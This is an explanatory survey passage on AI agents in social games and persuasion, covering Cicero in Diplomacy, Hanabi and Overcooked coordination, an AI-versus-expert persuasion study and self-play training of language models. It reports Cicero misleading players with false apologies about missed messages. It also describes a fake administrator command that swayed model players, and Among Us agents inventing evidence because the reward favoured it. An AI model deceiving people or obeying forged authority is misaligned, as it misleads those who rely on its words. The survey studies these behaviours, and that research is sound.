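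Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a *broken commitment* whenever a player promised an order in a message and did not give it. This includes honest changes of plan that the player didn't tell the other side about. The researchers also asked the human participants to mark messages they considered deceptive. Overall, they found that Cicero deceived less than people did, and they treated this partly as a weakness, since top players use deception when they prepare to betray an ally.

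Zijlstra describes behaviour that a count of broken promises would miss. When Cicero planned to attack a player, the filter rejected honest drafts because they would have revealed the attack, so Cicero sent nothing. On the next turn it often apologised, saying it had not seen the player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. This excuse frequently worked, at least the first time. Zijlstra thinks the language model learned it from human games, where people often use it after a silence.

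The silence resulted from optimisation, because the filter blocked messages that would reduce Cicero's expected score. The excuse came from imitation. It was a false statement about the past, whereas the intent covered only future orders. Cicero thus misled people without stating a false plan, so its developers' claim about honesty is accurate only in a limited sense. Zijlstra does not say how often this happened, so his account does not show whether Cicero was more or less honest than a typical human player.

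### Language models without Diplomacy training

Newer language models can play the full game without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave general-purpose models a written description of the board, the legal orders and each unit's surroundings. Each model played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model.

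Larger models generally did better, with OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 at the top, but they still made many basic errors, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders. The prompt also made a large difference. Devstral-Small won three of ten games as France with a basic prompt and nine with one that urged constant attack. A low score may therefore reflect excessive caution that a different prompt would remove.

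Negotiation did not always help the stronger player. Without negotiation, o3 clearly outscored Kimi K2, but with it the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 formed good relationships and then became reluctant to take territory from its allies. This explanation needs more testing, since each model played only 20 games in each condition.

In a separate experiment, every other power started out regarding Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey was told to win them over by a particular method. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness. A fake administrator's command to obey was equally successful and shifted attitudes more than twice as far. The recipients were all copies of Mistral-Small, another small model, so the results may reflect its weaknesses more than how persuasion works in general.

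*DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a language model for no-press play, and *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to label the tactics in players' messages and relate them to success. Duffy and colleagues' scores cannot be compared with Cicero's, because their models played only against other models. Those models are also more than a year old, so current ones may play considerably better. Cicero's league games are still much stronger evidence about negotiating with people, because its opponents were 82 human players who could ignore it, betray it or form an alliance against it.

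## Cooperating with people in Hanabi and Overcooked

In Hanabi and Overcooked, all players share one score and have no opponent, so a program's result with a person depends on how well the two play together. This makes both games useful for studying social skill apart from competition. Overcooked is less suited to this than Hanabi, because in some kitchens one fast player can do most of the work alone.

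Hanabi is a card game in which two to five players build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. Discarding restores a token. A perfect game scores 25, and under the rules most researchers use, a team that makes three wrong plays scores zero. Hints are so scarce that experienced players give them extra meanings by convention.

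The research version of Overcooked is a simplified video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. In Coordination Ring, one of the five standard kitchens, the cooks can circle clockwise or anticlockwise equally well, but they block each other unless both go in the same direction.

### Self-play agents in the kitchen

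Carroll and colleagues built this version in 2019 to test whether agents trained by self-play could cooperate with people. They recorded 12 to 17 games between people in each kitchen and trained one imitation policy on each half of the games. They then trained an agent to score as highly as possible with the first policy as its partner, and used the second policy in place of a person during tests. In most kitchens the agent had to start with some self-play, because otherwise it learned to let its partner do all the work.

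The self-play agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with the imitated human, they struggled to match the score of a plain imitation policy, and the agent trained with a human model beat both. The imitated human's mistakes explain only part of the drop, because an agent trained with that same imitated human did much better with it than the self-play agents did.

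The pattern was similar but weaker among 60 real people, each of whom played with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model did better than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against plain self-play) after the team removed 41 games, including many in which people mainly got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games included, the lead over plain self-play fell just short of significance.

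In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually moved in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while their human partner filled the other. Carroll and colleagues think the gap was smaller with real people because people learned to work around these habits, which the imitation policy could not do.

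They also considered whether any sufficiently varied partner might have helped as much, since an imitation policy behaves somewhat erratically and so exposes an agent trained with it to a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because agents trained in a population had the same problems as the self-play agents, though that population had only three members.

### Near-perfect Hanabi with a copy

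In Hanabi, self-play can produce private codes. Carroll and colleagues describe earlier agents that hinted "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that its newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand. Such codes can also fail between agents from separate runs of the same training program, as DORA's conventions did in Diplomacy. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which introduced the game as a benchmark, learning agents from separate runs scored barely above zero when paired.

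Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected published two-player scores, including these:

| Agent | With its own copy | With agents from separate runs | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD, trained by self-play | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
| SAD, also trained to predict which cards are playable | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| The same, with other-play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

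The scores come from papers with different test conditions, and the scores with people come from a small experiment. Still, all three agents look equally good when they play with copies of themselves, and the second shows that agents from separate training runs can agree with one another but be of little use to human partners.

Other-play, which Hu and colleagues also used in their lever game, relies in Hanabi on the fact that swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged. If $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ is the average score of two policies playing together, self-play maximises $J(\pi,\pi)$, while other-play maximises

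$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi,\phi(\pi))\big],$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling of the five colours. Suppose an agent starts to use "red" to mean "play your newest card". After relabelling, its partner might attach that meaning to blue, so the code fails in training and the agent drops it.

The numbers on the cards are not interchangeable, because a 1 must be played before a 2. Agents trained with other-play can therefore still develop a private code based on numbers, which may be one reason the agent did so much worse with people than with agents from other runs. Other-play also requires someone to specify the game's symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that finding these symmetries is computationally hard, and report competitive results with a method that doesn't need them. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025)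 instead presents a method that learns symmetries, including a broader class than simple relabelling.

### People preferred the rule-based partner

Siu and colleagues then tested the other-play agent with 29 people, most of whom rated themselves as experienced players. Each person played three games with it and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules, without knowing which was which.

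The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), although a study of this size could miss a modest difference. Players clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question about trust, teamwork and understanding. According to MIT's account of the study, *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found the learned agent unpredictable and unreliable, and disliked playing with it even when the team scored well.

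SmartBot's programmer wrote common human conventions into its rules, which a learning agent could have learned from human games. Players may therefore have preferred SmartBot mainly for these conventions rather than for being rule-based. The scores fit this explanation, because knowing the conventions helps most with a partner that follows them. More experienced players scored higher with SmartBot, while the link between experience and score was not significant with the other-play agent.

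A larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion about scores. In it, 241 people played with a selection of Hanabi agents, and a team's score only weakly predicted how much the person liked the agent. How varied the agent's actions were, and how often it made plainly good or bad moves, predicted this better. The study left out agents that imitate people because their developers had not released them, so it can't show whether people would have liked those more.

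### Training with partners of varied skill

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) was a much better test of the idea that an agent can learn to cooperate with people by training with any sufficiently varied partners. Its method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, starts with 32 separate self-play runs and saves three copies of each agent: one from before training, one that has reached half its final score, and one fully trained. A new agent then learns to score as highly as possible with all 96 frozen partners. The separate runs provide different conventions, and the saved copies provide different levels of skill. Because the partners never change, the new agent has to adapt to them.

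Training with partners of different skill levels more than doubled the agent's deliveries. The new agent and a model that imitated human play delivered 10.6 soups per game together, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with fully trained partners. Increasing the number of self-play runs from 4 to 32 raised deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, but going up to 128 runs added almost nothing.

The team then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with different agents. The Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups with them than agents trained by self-play, agents trained together in a population, or an agent trained with a human model by Carroll's method. People also preferred it to all three, though the preference over the agent trained with a human model was only just significant (p = 0.047). The Fictitious Co-Play agent used the two pots about equally often, as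 people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

### Can varied partners replace human data?

The Overcooked result shows that training with varied partners can work better than training with a model built from a small amount of human data. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games between people in each kitchen and trained the human model on half of that data, or about ten minutes of play per kitchen at the speed used in their experiment with people. A model trained on more games might have been a better training partner.

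Human data also influenced the new agent indirectly, though the agent did not train on it. The team paired agents with a model that imitated human play, then used the results to choose 32 self-play runs and to help decide which agents to test with people. A developer with no human data would have had to make these choices in some other way.

Small kitchens also offer few conventions to learn. Suppose a game has $m$ conventions and each self-play run is equally likely to settle on any of them. The probability that none of 32 runs finds the one people use is

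$$\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{32}.$$

This probability is less than one in a billion with two equally likely conventions, such as clockwise and anticlockwise, about 3% with 10, and 72% with 100. Real conventions are not equally likely, and self-play may almost never find some that people use. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that more complex games may need an unrealistically large number of partners.

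An agent that has encountered every convention in training must also work out which one its current partner follows. In Overcooked it can watch which way the person walks, but in a single round of the North and South game it would have no evidence of the partner's convention.

A training pool of partners that all try to maximise the score also leaves out people who want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who prefers to make tomato soup in a kitchen that also has onions. The Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored this preference and added onions to the person's tomatoes, which produced worthless soup. The paper proposes adding partners with such preferences to the pool, but then someone has to guess which preferences people may have.

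### The 2025 Hanabi challenge

Hanabi has far more possible conventions than a small Overcooked kitchen. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) compared the main methods in Hanabi using stand-ins for people. To build the stand-ins, they trained imitation policies on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, then improved them by self-play with a KL penalty, much as in Diplodocus. They keep the stand-ins on their own server and have released only 3,079 of the human games, to encourage methods that need little data.

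| Agent | Human games used in training | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with an imitated human | Full collection | 22.6 | 18.8 |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.0 | – |
| Trained with an imitated human | Released games | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-play | None | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Imitation, then self-play with a KL penalty | Released games | 12.8 | 14.0 |
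| Self-play | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with conventions described in its prompt | None specifically | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Imitation alone | Released games | 2.1 | 3.3 |

In two-player Hanabi, Fictitious Co-Play did much worse than the agents trained with an imitation of a human player, despite having 144 training partners. The researchers trained it only once, so another run might do somewhat better, but the result suggests that it succeeded in Overcooked partly because the kitchens are simple.

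The best method without human data, *off-belief learning*, trains a series of versions instead of relying on varied partners. The first acts only on what the game reveals, so it takes hints literally. The second learns to play well with a partner that behaves like the first, and so on up to the fourth, which is the version in the table. Conventions develop step by step from the literal meaning of the hints, which leaves less room for arbitrary codes. Human conventions may have partly similar origins, which would explain why this agent plays so well with people.

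The off-belief learning agent beat every agent trained on the 1,858 released two-player games, but not the agent whose training partner learned from the full collection. That agent had an advantage because the test partners learned from the same games as its training partner. Dizdarević and colleagues took the off-belief agent from earlier work, so it may have had more training than the agents they trained themselves.

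All these scores depend on how well the stand-ins represent people. In two-player games, the stand-ins' first choice matches the human move 63% of the time. They learned from a community that follows one family of conventions, and a person who learned Hanabi at home may play quite differently. The researchers say that games with real people are still needed to validate the stand-ins.

DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose language model, scored 5.4 in the two-player game when its prompt described only the current position. Adding the conventions to the prompt raised its score to 9.9, although it still scored zero in at least half its games. In the three-player game it did better than any agent trained on the released games. It played only 100 games in each setting, while the other agents played 1,000. Far stronger models have appeared since.

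An agent that works with people in real time must also act quickly. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) presents a language-model agent designed to cook alongside people in a version of Overcooked where each time step lasts a quarter of a second and food can burn. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by using turn-based games such as Hanabi, but it studies models playing with one another, which provides little evidence of how well they would play with people.

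### Playing better with strangers than experts do

A program's near-perfect score with a copy of itself shows that two identical programs can coordinate. To exceed people at cooperation, a program has to score higher with a stranger than a skilled person would. Testing this requires people to play with the same kinds of partner as the program, which many studies leave out. Strouse and colleagues, for example, compared their agent only with other agents. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people, and in some kitchens their agent trained with a model of human play scored significantly higher with people than people did with each other, although those people were ordinary online recruits.

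*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two programs with Hanabi experts who had each played for more than 500 hours. The experts and programs took turns playing with a varied group of people they had not practised with. Everyone had a random username, and the programs waited before moving so that their speed would not reveal that they were programs. One program had trained with a partner that imitated human play, and the other, piKL3, also used search that stayed close to human play. Both programs scored higher than the experts.

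The programs tended to do better with less experienced partners, while the experts kept a clear lead with other experts. Each group had few games, so this difference is uncertain. The experts may also have been less used to this setting, since advanced players rarely choose the standard two-player game and often play with people they know. Even so, the study shows that the programs cooperated with strangers better than skilled people did. They reached that level with human data and outcome feedback, without competing against anyone.

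There is weaker evidence that training with varied partners can achieve something similar. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent called CoMeDi to handle deliberately different conventions and tested it with 25 people. In Coordination Ring, it scored higher with them than an expert human partner did, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). Coordination Ring is a single small kitchen with two main conventions, where varied partners are most likely to be enough.

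Comparing a program's score with a published human average is less reliable. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of people on hanab.live, while the two-player games released for the 2025 challenge average 23.4. None of the 2025 games scored below 13, so the sample contains no games that ended in zero. *The Hanabi Challenge* notes that people often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which distorts any average from online records.

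Recent Overcooked studies have tested more methods with people, but mostly in similar kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied partners and environments in training, then had 73 people play in one of two standard kitchens. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) extended the tests to teams of three. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained its agent with varied, deliberately imperfect partners and tested it with 40 people in one-minute games. Teams that included a person generally scored lower than teams made up only of programs, which the paper attributes to differences in people's experience with Overcooked.

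Such short games may favour the programs. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports Overcooked experiments in which pairs of people improved from one game to the next as they worked out shared strategies, while person-program teams stayed at about the same level. A program that is a better partner for a stranger than a skilled person is in the first minute could therefore still fall behind once two people have had time to get used to each other.

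## Language models that persuade people and play strategic games

Language models start as imitators, like Maia and Allie, but they learn from the writing of millions of people on almost every subject. Developers then train them further with rewards, mostly without an opponent. The models' results in persuasion and strategic games therefore help show how far a program can get without competing during training.

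### From predicting text to training with rewards

A language model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pre-training, the first stage of training, uses the same imitation objective as in chess and Go, with the text so far as the position and the next token as the move.

A model with only this training continues a text, so it may not answer a question. According to *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), developers typically next fine-tune the model on example answers, which is more imitation, and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that stage, people compare answers, and training favours the kind they prefer.

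Reasoning models also learn from *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks whether an answer is correct. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, credit rewards of this kind with the large improvements in OpenAI's o1 and in DeepSeek-R1. In one common method, the model answers the same question several times, and training compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

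If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the right answers get an advantage $A_i$ of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all eight are wrong, their rewards don't differ, so the model has nothing to learn from. Imitation therefore has to make the model good enough to succeed sometimes, much as human replays did for AlphaStar.

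### Persuading strangers better than debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, talked with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had, and they measured every effect against a control group that chatted with a model about something non-political.

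The human persuaders received considerable help. A three-week tournament among 1,154 online workers selected roughly the most persuasive tenth. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The best could win £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation. The professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had a median of about 10,000 career conversations.

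| Persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Workers selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four leads are based on the AI models' combined results from three experiments, in which the models shifted agreement by about 13 points. The lead over the coached debaters is based only on the experiment those debaters took part in. By that stricter comparison, the debaters trailed the models by 6.0 points before coaching.

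During eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and could see what the AI would have written at any point. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The model increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The roughly three-to-one ratio between these effects is imprecise because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is better established,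 with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes had faded when 2,782 participants rated the positions again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving the AI 1.5 points ahead. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment.

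### Did the models train to persuade?

The experiments used Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hackenburg and colleagues steered the models with written instructions and report no training on persuasion outcomes. For the policy conversations, they told the models to provide information, because this had been the most effective strategy in earlier experiments. People therefore used feedback from persuasion outcomes to choose an instruction rather than to change the models' parameters.

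The models out-persuaded experts without any reported training in persuasion contests. This doesn't show that imitation alone is enough, because their developers may have trained them in other ways that help with persuasion. Human feedback, for example, could favour answers that sound convincing. Training on persuasion outcomes might make models more persuasive still, and the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the study, restricts access to the transcripts partly because somebody could use them for such training.

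### Speed, facts or patience?

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Some of that difference arose because the chat platform blocked copying and pasting and did not let human persuaders type while they waited for a reply. To test how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words per message. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

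The AI's lead over the best human group therefore depended on writing more text and writing it faster. The experiment limited length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. Testing long, slow messages and short, fast ones separately would help settle that.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text was persuasive mainly because it contained more facts. The limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, while ratings of how well they felt understood fell by about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. When the analysis controlled for the number of claims, the AI had no significant advantage.

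This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the limits themselves, because nobody varied the number of claims on its own. One comparison also fits the explanation poorly. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five, but they were as persuasive as a restricted AI that made about 12. Each of the debaters' claims was apparently more persuasive, so something besides the number of claims must matter too.

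The claims could persuade people even if they were false. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were hardly more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false.

Patience explains less of the results. The restricted AI averaged 6.4 exchanges per conversation and the unrestricted version 6.5, so conversation length can't explain the difference in their performance. Human persuaders also showed no sign of tiring over successive conversations. But the coached debaters averaged only 4.7 exchanges, so staying in the conversation longer may have helped the restricted AI match them.

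### What persuasion shows about social competence

Changing a stranger's mind is a social skill, and the models were better at it than people who had trained for years. But the task leaves out much of what makes social life difficult. The participants had no plans that conflicted with the persuader's, could not retaliate, and would not meet the persuader again. A Diplomacy player has to make promises, judge other people's, and deal with the consequences for the rest of the game. Cicero scored well at Diplomacy, although it persuaded people less often than human players did.

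The models' advantage may also be smaller outside a text chat. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may respond differently to a friend or doctor they trust, or to someone speaking face to face. Within the chat, participants rated Claude as more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so a lack of warmth was not limiting its persuasiveness. Those ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, as the researchers note for similar questions.

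### SPIRAL trains language models against themselves

Self-play can train a language model on games directly. Liu and colleagues trained one on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. The model plays both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. Each side receives a reward only at the end of the game, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. As in AlphaGo's self-play stage, training makes everything the winner wrote more probable and everything the loser wrote less probable.

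The two sides of a game may not have equal chances, since the first player in noughts and crosses has an advantage. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average result $b_{G,p}$ for each game $G$ and role $p$, and subtracts it from the result $R_p$:

$$A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

Training subtracts each player's average score from its result, so if the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

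Liu and colleagues measured playing strength by having models play against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They compared the self-play model with the model it started from, which had little training beyond predicting text, and with an instruction-tuned model.

| Game | Starting model | Instruction-tuned model | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 17.5% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Kuhn poker | 21.5% | 48.5% | 53.9% |
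| Simple negotiation | 15.6% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| Three games not used in training, average | 19.2% | 66.1% | 71.8% |
| All six games, average | 18.7% | 57.6% | 59.5% |

Self-play more than tripled the starting model's average win rate, but that model was so weak that it won less often than a program that moved at random in noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker. The self-play model finished only two points ahead of the instruction-tuned model and was 13 points behind it in negotiation, the most social of the three training games.

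Self-play also improved results on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, although training included no such problems. The average for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7%. Liu and colleagues found that habits such as working through cases one at a time became more common in the games and also appeared in the model's mathematics. A model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 improved much less, from 60.4% to 61.8%. Qwen3-4B-Base may therefore have learned some things from self-play that other reward training would also have taught it.

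Training against a changing opponent seems to have helped. A model that trained against a fixed version of Gemini learned to beat it 62.5% of the time but gained less on the reasoning tests. In self-play, the win rate against a recent copy stayed just above 50%, so the games remained difficult. Both methods were competitive, so comparing them can't show whether the other player had to be a rival.

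### MARSHAL adds a cooperative game

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing that in *MARSHAL*. They used self-play to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on each of three games (noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi) and another copy on all three. The copy trained only on Hanabi never had an opponent, because the two players in that game share a score.

The copy trained on all three games improved by 28.7% in Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game, and by 22.9% in a harder version of Hanabi, neither of which it had trained on. Its opponents in the competitive games were search programs or equilibrium strategies. In Hanabi it played with itself, so the result is weak evidence of how it would play with a person.

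Yuan and colleagues also gave the models seven tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Each model answered alone, in a system where copies debate, and in a system where copies work together. The table gives the average scores.

| Games used in training | Alone | Debating | Working together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.7% | 72.5% | 79.1% |
| Noughts and crosses | 63.5% | 75.0% | 80.2% |
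| Kuhn poker | 61.4% | 74.5% | 81.5% |
| Small Hanabi | 62.1% | 73.7% | 81.5% |
| All three | 62.8% | 76.0% | 82.2% |

The model trained only on Hanabi improved in all three settings, so self-play could produce these gains without an opponent. Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for collaboration. The evidence for this is weak, because copies of the poker model working together did exactly as well as copies of the Hanabi model. The differences between games are also small compared with the likely noise. One of the seven tests, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems. The largest gain on any test when copies debated or worked together was 10 percentage points on this competition, which amounts to three more correct answers.

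Training against a fixed opponent again produced narrower skills than self-play. A model trained against an expert program at noughts and crosses became better at that game than the self-play model, but worse at Connect Four. A model trained against a fixed poker expert scored zero in every game except Kuhn poker. This fits the autocurriculum argument that a learner needs a changing source of problems. In Hanabi, a partner that was also learning could provide one.

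### Rewarding useful messages in a social deduction game

In a social deduction game, players have to work out which of them is an enemy. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified version of Among Us with four crewmates and one imposter. The crewmates move between rooms and complete tasks while the imposter tries to kill them. When someone finds a body, the players discuss what they saw and vote to eject a suspect. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish their tasks.

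Winning and losing gives a player little information about its messages, because a team can win despite a useless remark or lose despite a helpful one. Sarkar and colleagues added two more direct signals. For listening, they trained each crewmate to name the true imposter after every message. For speaking, they rewarded the change in the other players' beliefs. If $B_t$ is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates give to the true imposter, a message earns

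$$r_t = B_t - B_{t'},$$

where $t'$ is the time just before the message. If three crewmates move from probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the speaker earns 0.5. This rewards the model directly for changing minds, which Hackenburg and colleagues did not do.

The crewmates used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text but not on human games of Among Us. When trained with both the listening signal and the speaking reward, it won about twice as often as with reinforcement learning on game rewards alone, and over three times as often as a model more than four times its size that wasn't trained on the game. Most of the improvement came from the listening signal. The researchers then alternated training between crewmates and imposters, and the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56% against imposters trained to beat them.

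Human text still mattered because it gave the model its language. Sarkar and colleagues used a KL penalty to keep the crewmates' messages close to those of the original model. When they set the penalty too low, the messages turned into random tokens. When they trained all the crewmates together, the crewmates sometimes learned to stay silent in discussions and vote out whoever spoke, which worked only because the imposter did not know the rule. The researchers prevented this by keeping one crewmate fixed, so the others had to work with a partner that did not follow the rule.

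The trained crewmates accused suspects and cited evidence, as people do, but they sometimes invented the evidence. The speaking reward encourages this, since a false story gets the same reward as a true one if it makes others suspect the right player.

None of these studies reports a match against people. SPIRAL and MARSHAL used other programs as opponents, and the Among Us crewmates faced trained imposters. The studies show that self-play can improve small language models, but not that it makes them better than people at any of these games.

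### SPIN is self-play that imitates

In SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, a language model competes with its earlier versions, but the data it competes over are examples of good answers. Each round takes a prompt $x$, an example answer $y$ from the dataset and an answer $y'$ from the previous version of the model, $\pi_k$. The new version $\pi$ maximises the average of

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_k(y' \mid x)}\right),$$

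where $\sigma$ is an increasing function and $\beta$ sets the scale. The model does well by making the example answer more probable, and its own earlier answer less probable, than before.

Suppose the examples give answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%, while the model gives each half the time. If the two answers are drawn independently, 35% of comparisons pair A from the examples with B from the model, and 15% pair B from the examples with A from the model, so training raises the model's probability of giving A. Once the model also gives A 70% of the time, each pairing occurs in 21% of comparisons and their effects cancel out, regardless of whether A is the better answer.

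Li and colleagues analysed SPIN as *adversarial imitation learning*, in which a learner tries to imitate an expert so closely that another player cannot tell their behaviour apart. They show that SPIN's objective is equivalent to reducing a statistical distance between the model's answers and the training examples. If people wrote those examples, the model is still being trained to match human behaviour, however many rounds of self-play follow.

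Their experiments also show little benefit from SPIN over ordinary supervised fine-tuning. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, Qwen3-4B averaged 64.8% after three rounds of SPIN, compared with 64.9% after supervised fine-tuning. For two other models, SPIN was ahead by less than 0.2 points. Li and colleagues' more stable version of SPIN beat supervised fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.8 points, but it has the same target.

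SPIN and SPIRAL both train a model using copies of itself. In SPIRAL, the rules of the game decide who won, so the model can benefit from a move that no person or program has shown it. But SPIN always counts the training example as better than the model's own answer, even if it isn't.

### Can learning from human data surpass human knowledge?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make a general case against relying on human data in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They accept that imitation can bring a system to a competent human level in many areas. But they argue that existing human data can't contain new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries, because these lie beyond what people already understand. They conclude that a system that learns only from such data is unlikely to surpass human knowledge in these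 areas.

Silver and Sutton extend the argument to rewards based on human judgement. If people rate a plan before anyone has tried it, training will not favour a better plan that the raters fail to appreciate. They therefore want systems to learn from the measured consequences of their own actions, such as a student's exam results for a system that teaches. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, that people who write out or check reasoning for a model can supply only the expertise they have.

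One reply is that text pools the knowledge of many people, so a model can surpass each of them without going beyond what they collectively know. Besides benefiting from a majority vote among them, a model may combine facts that no single person has put together. Some discoveries could come from such combinations, so the fact that nobody has written something down is weaker evidence that nobody could derive it from what people have written.

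The persuasion study illustrates how useful pooled knowledge can be. Within minutes, the models could produce dozens of claims on any of ten policies, which even prepared debaters could not do. They probably took most of those claims from human writing. A model can out-persuade every individual in a study without knowing anything new, so this differs from the kind of achievement Silver and Sutton have in mind, such as proving a new theorem.

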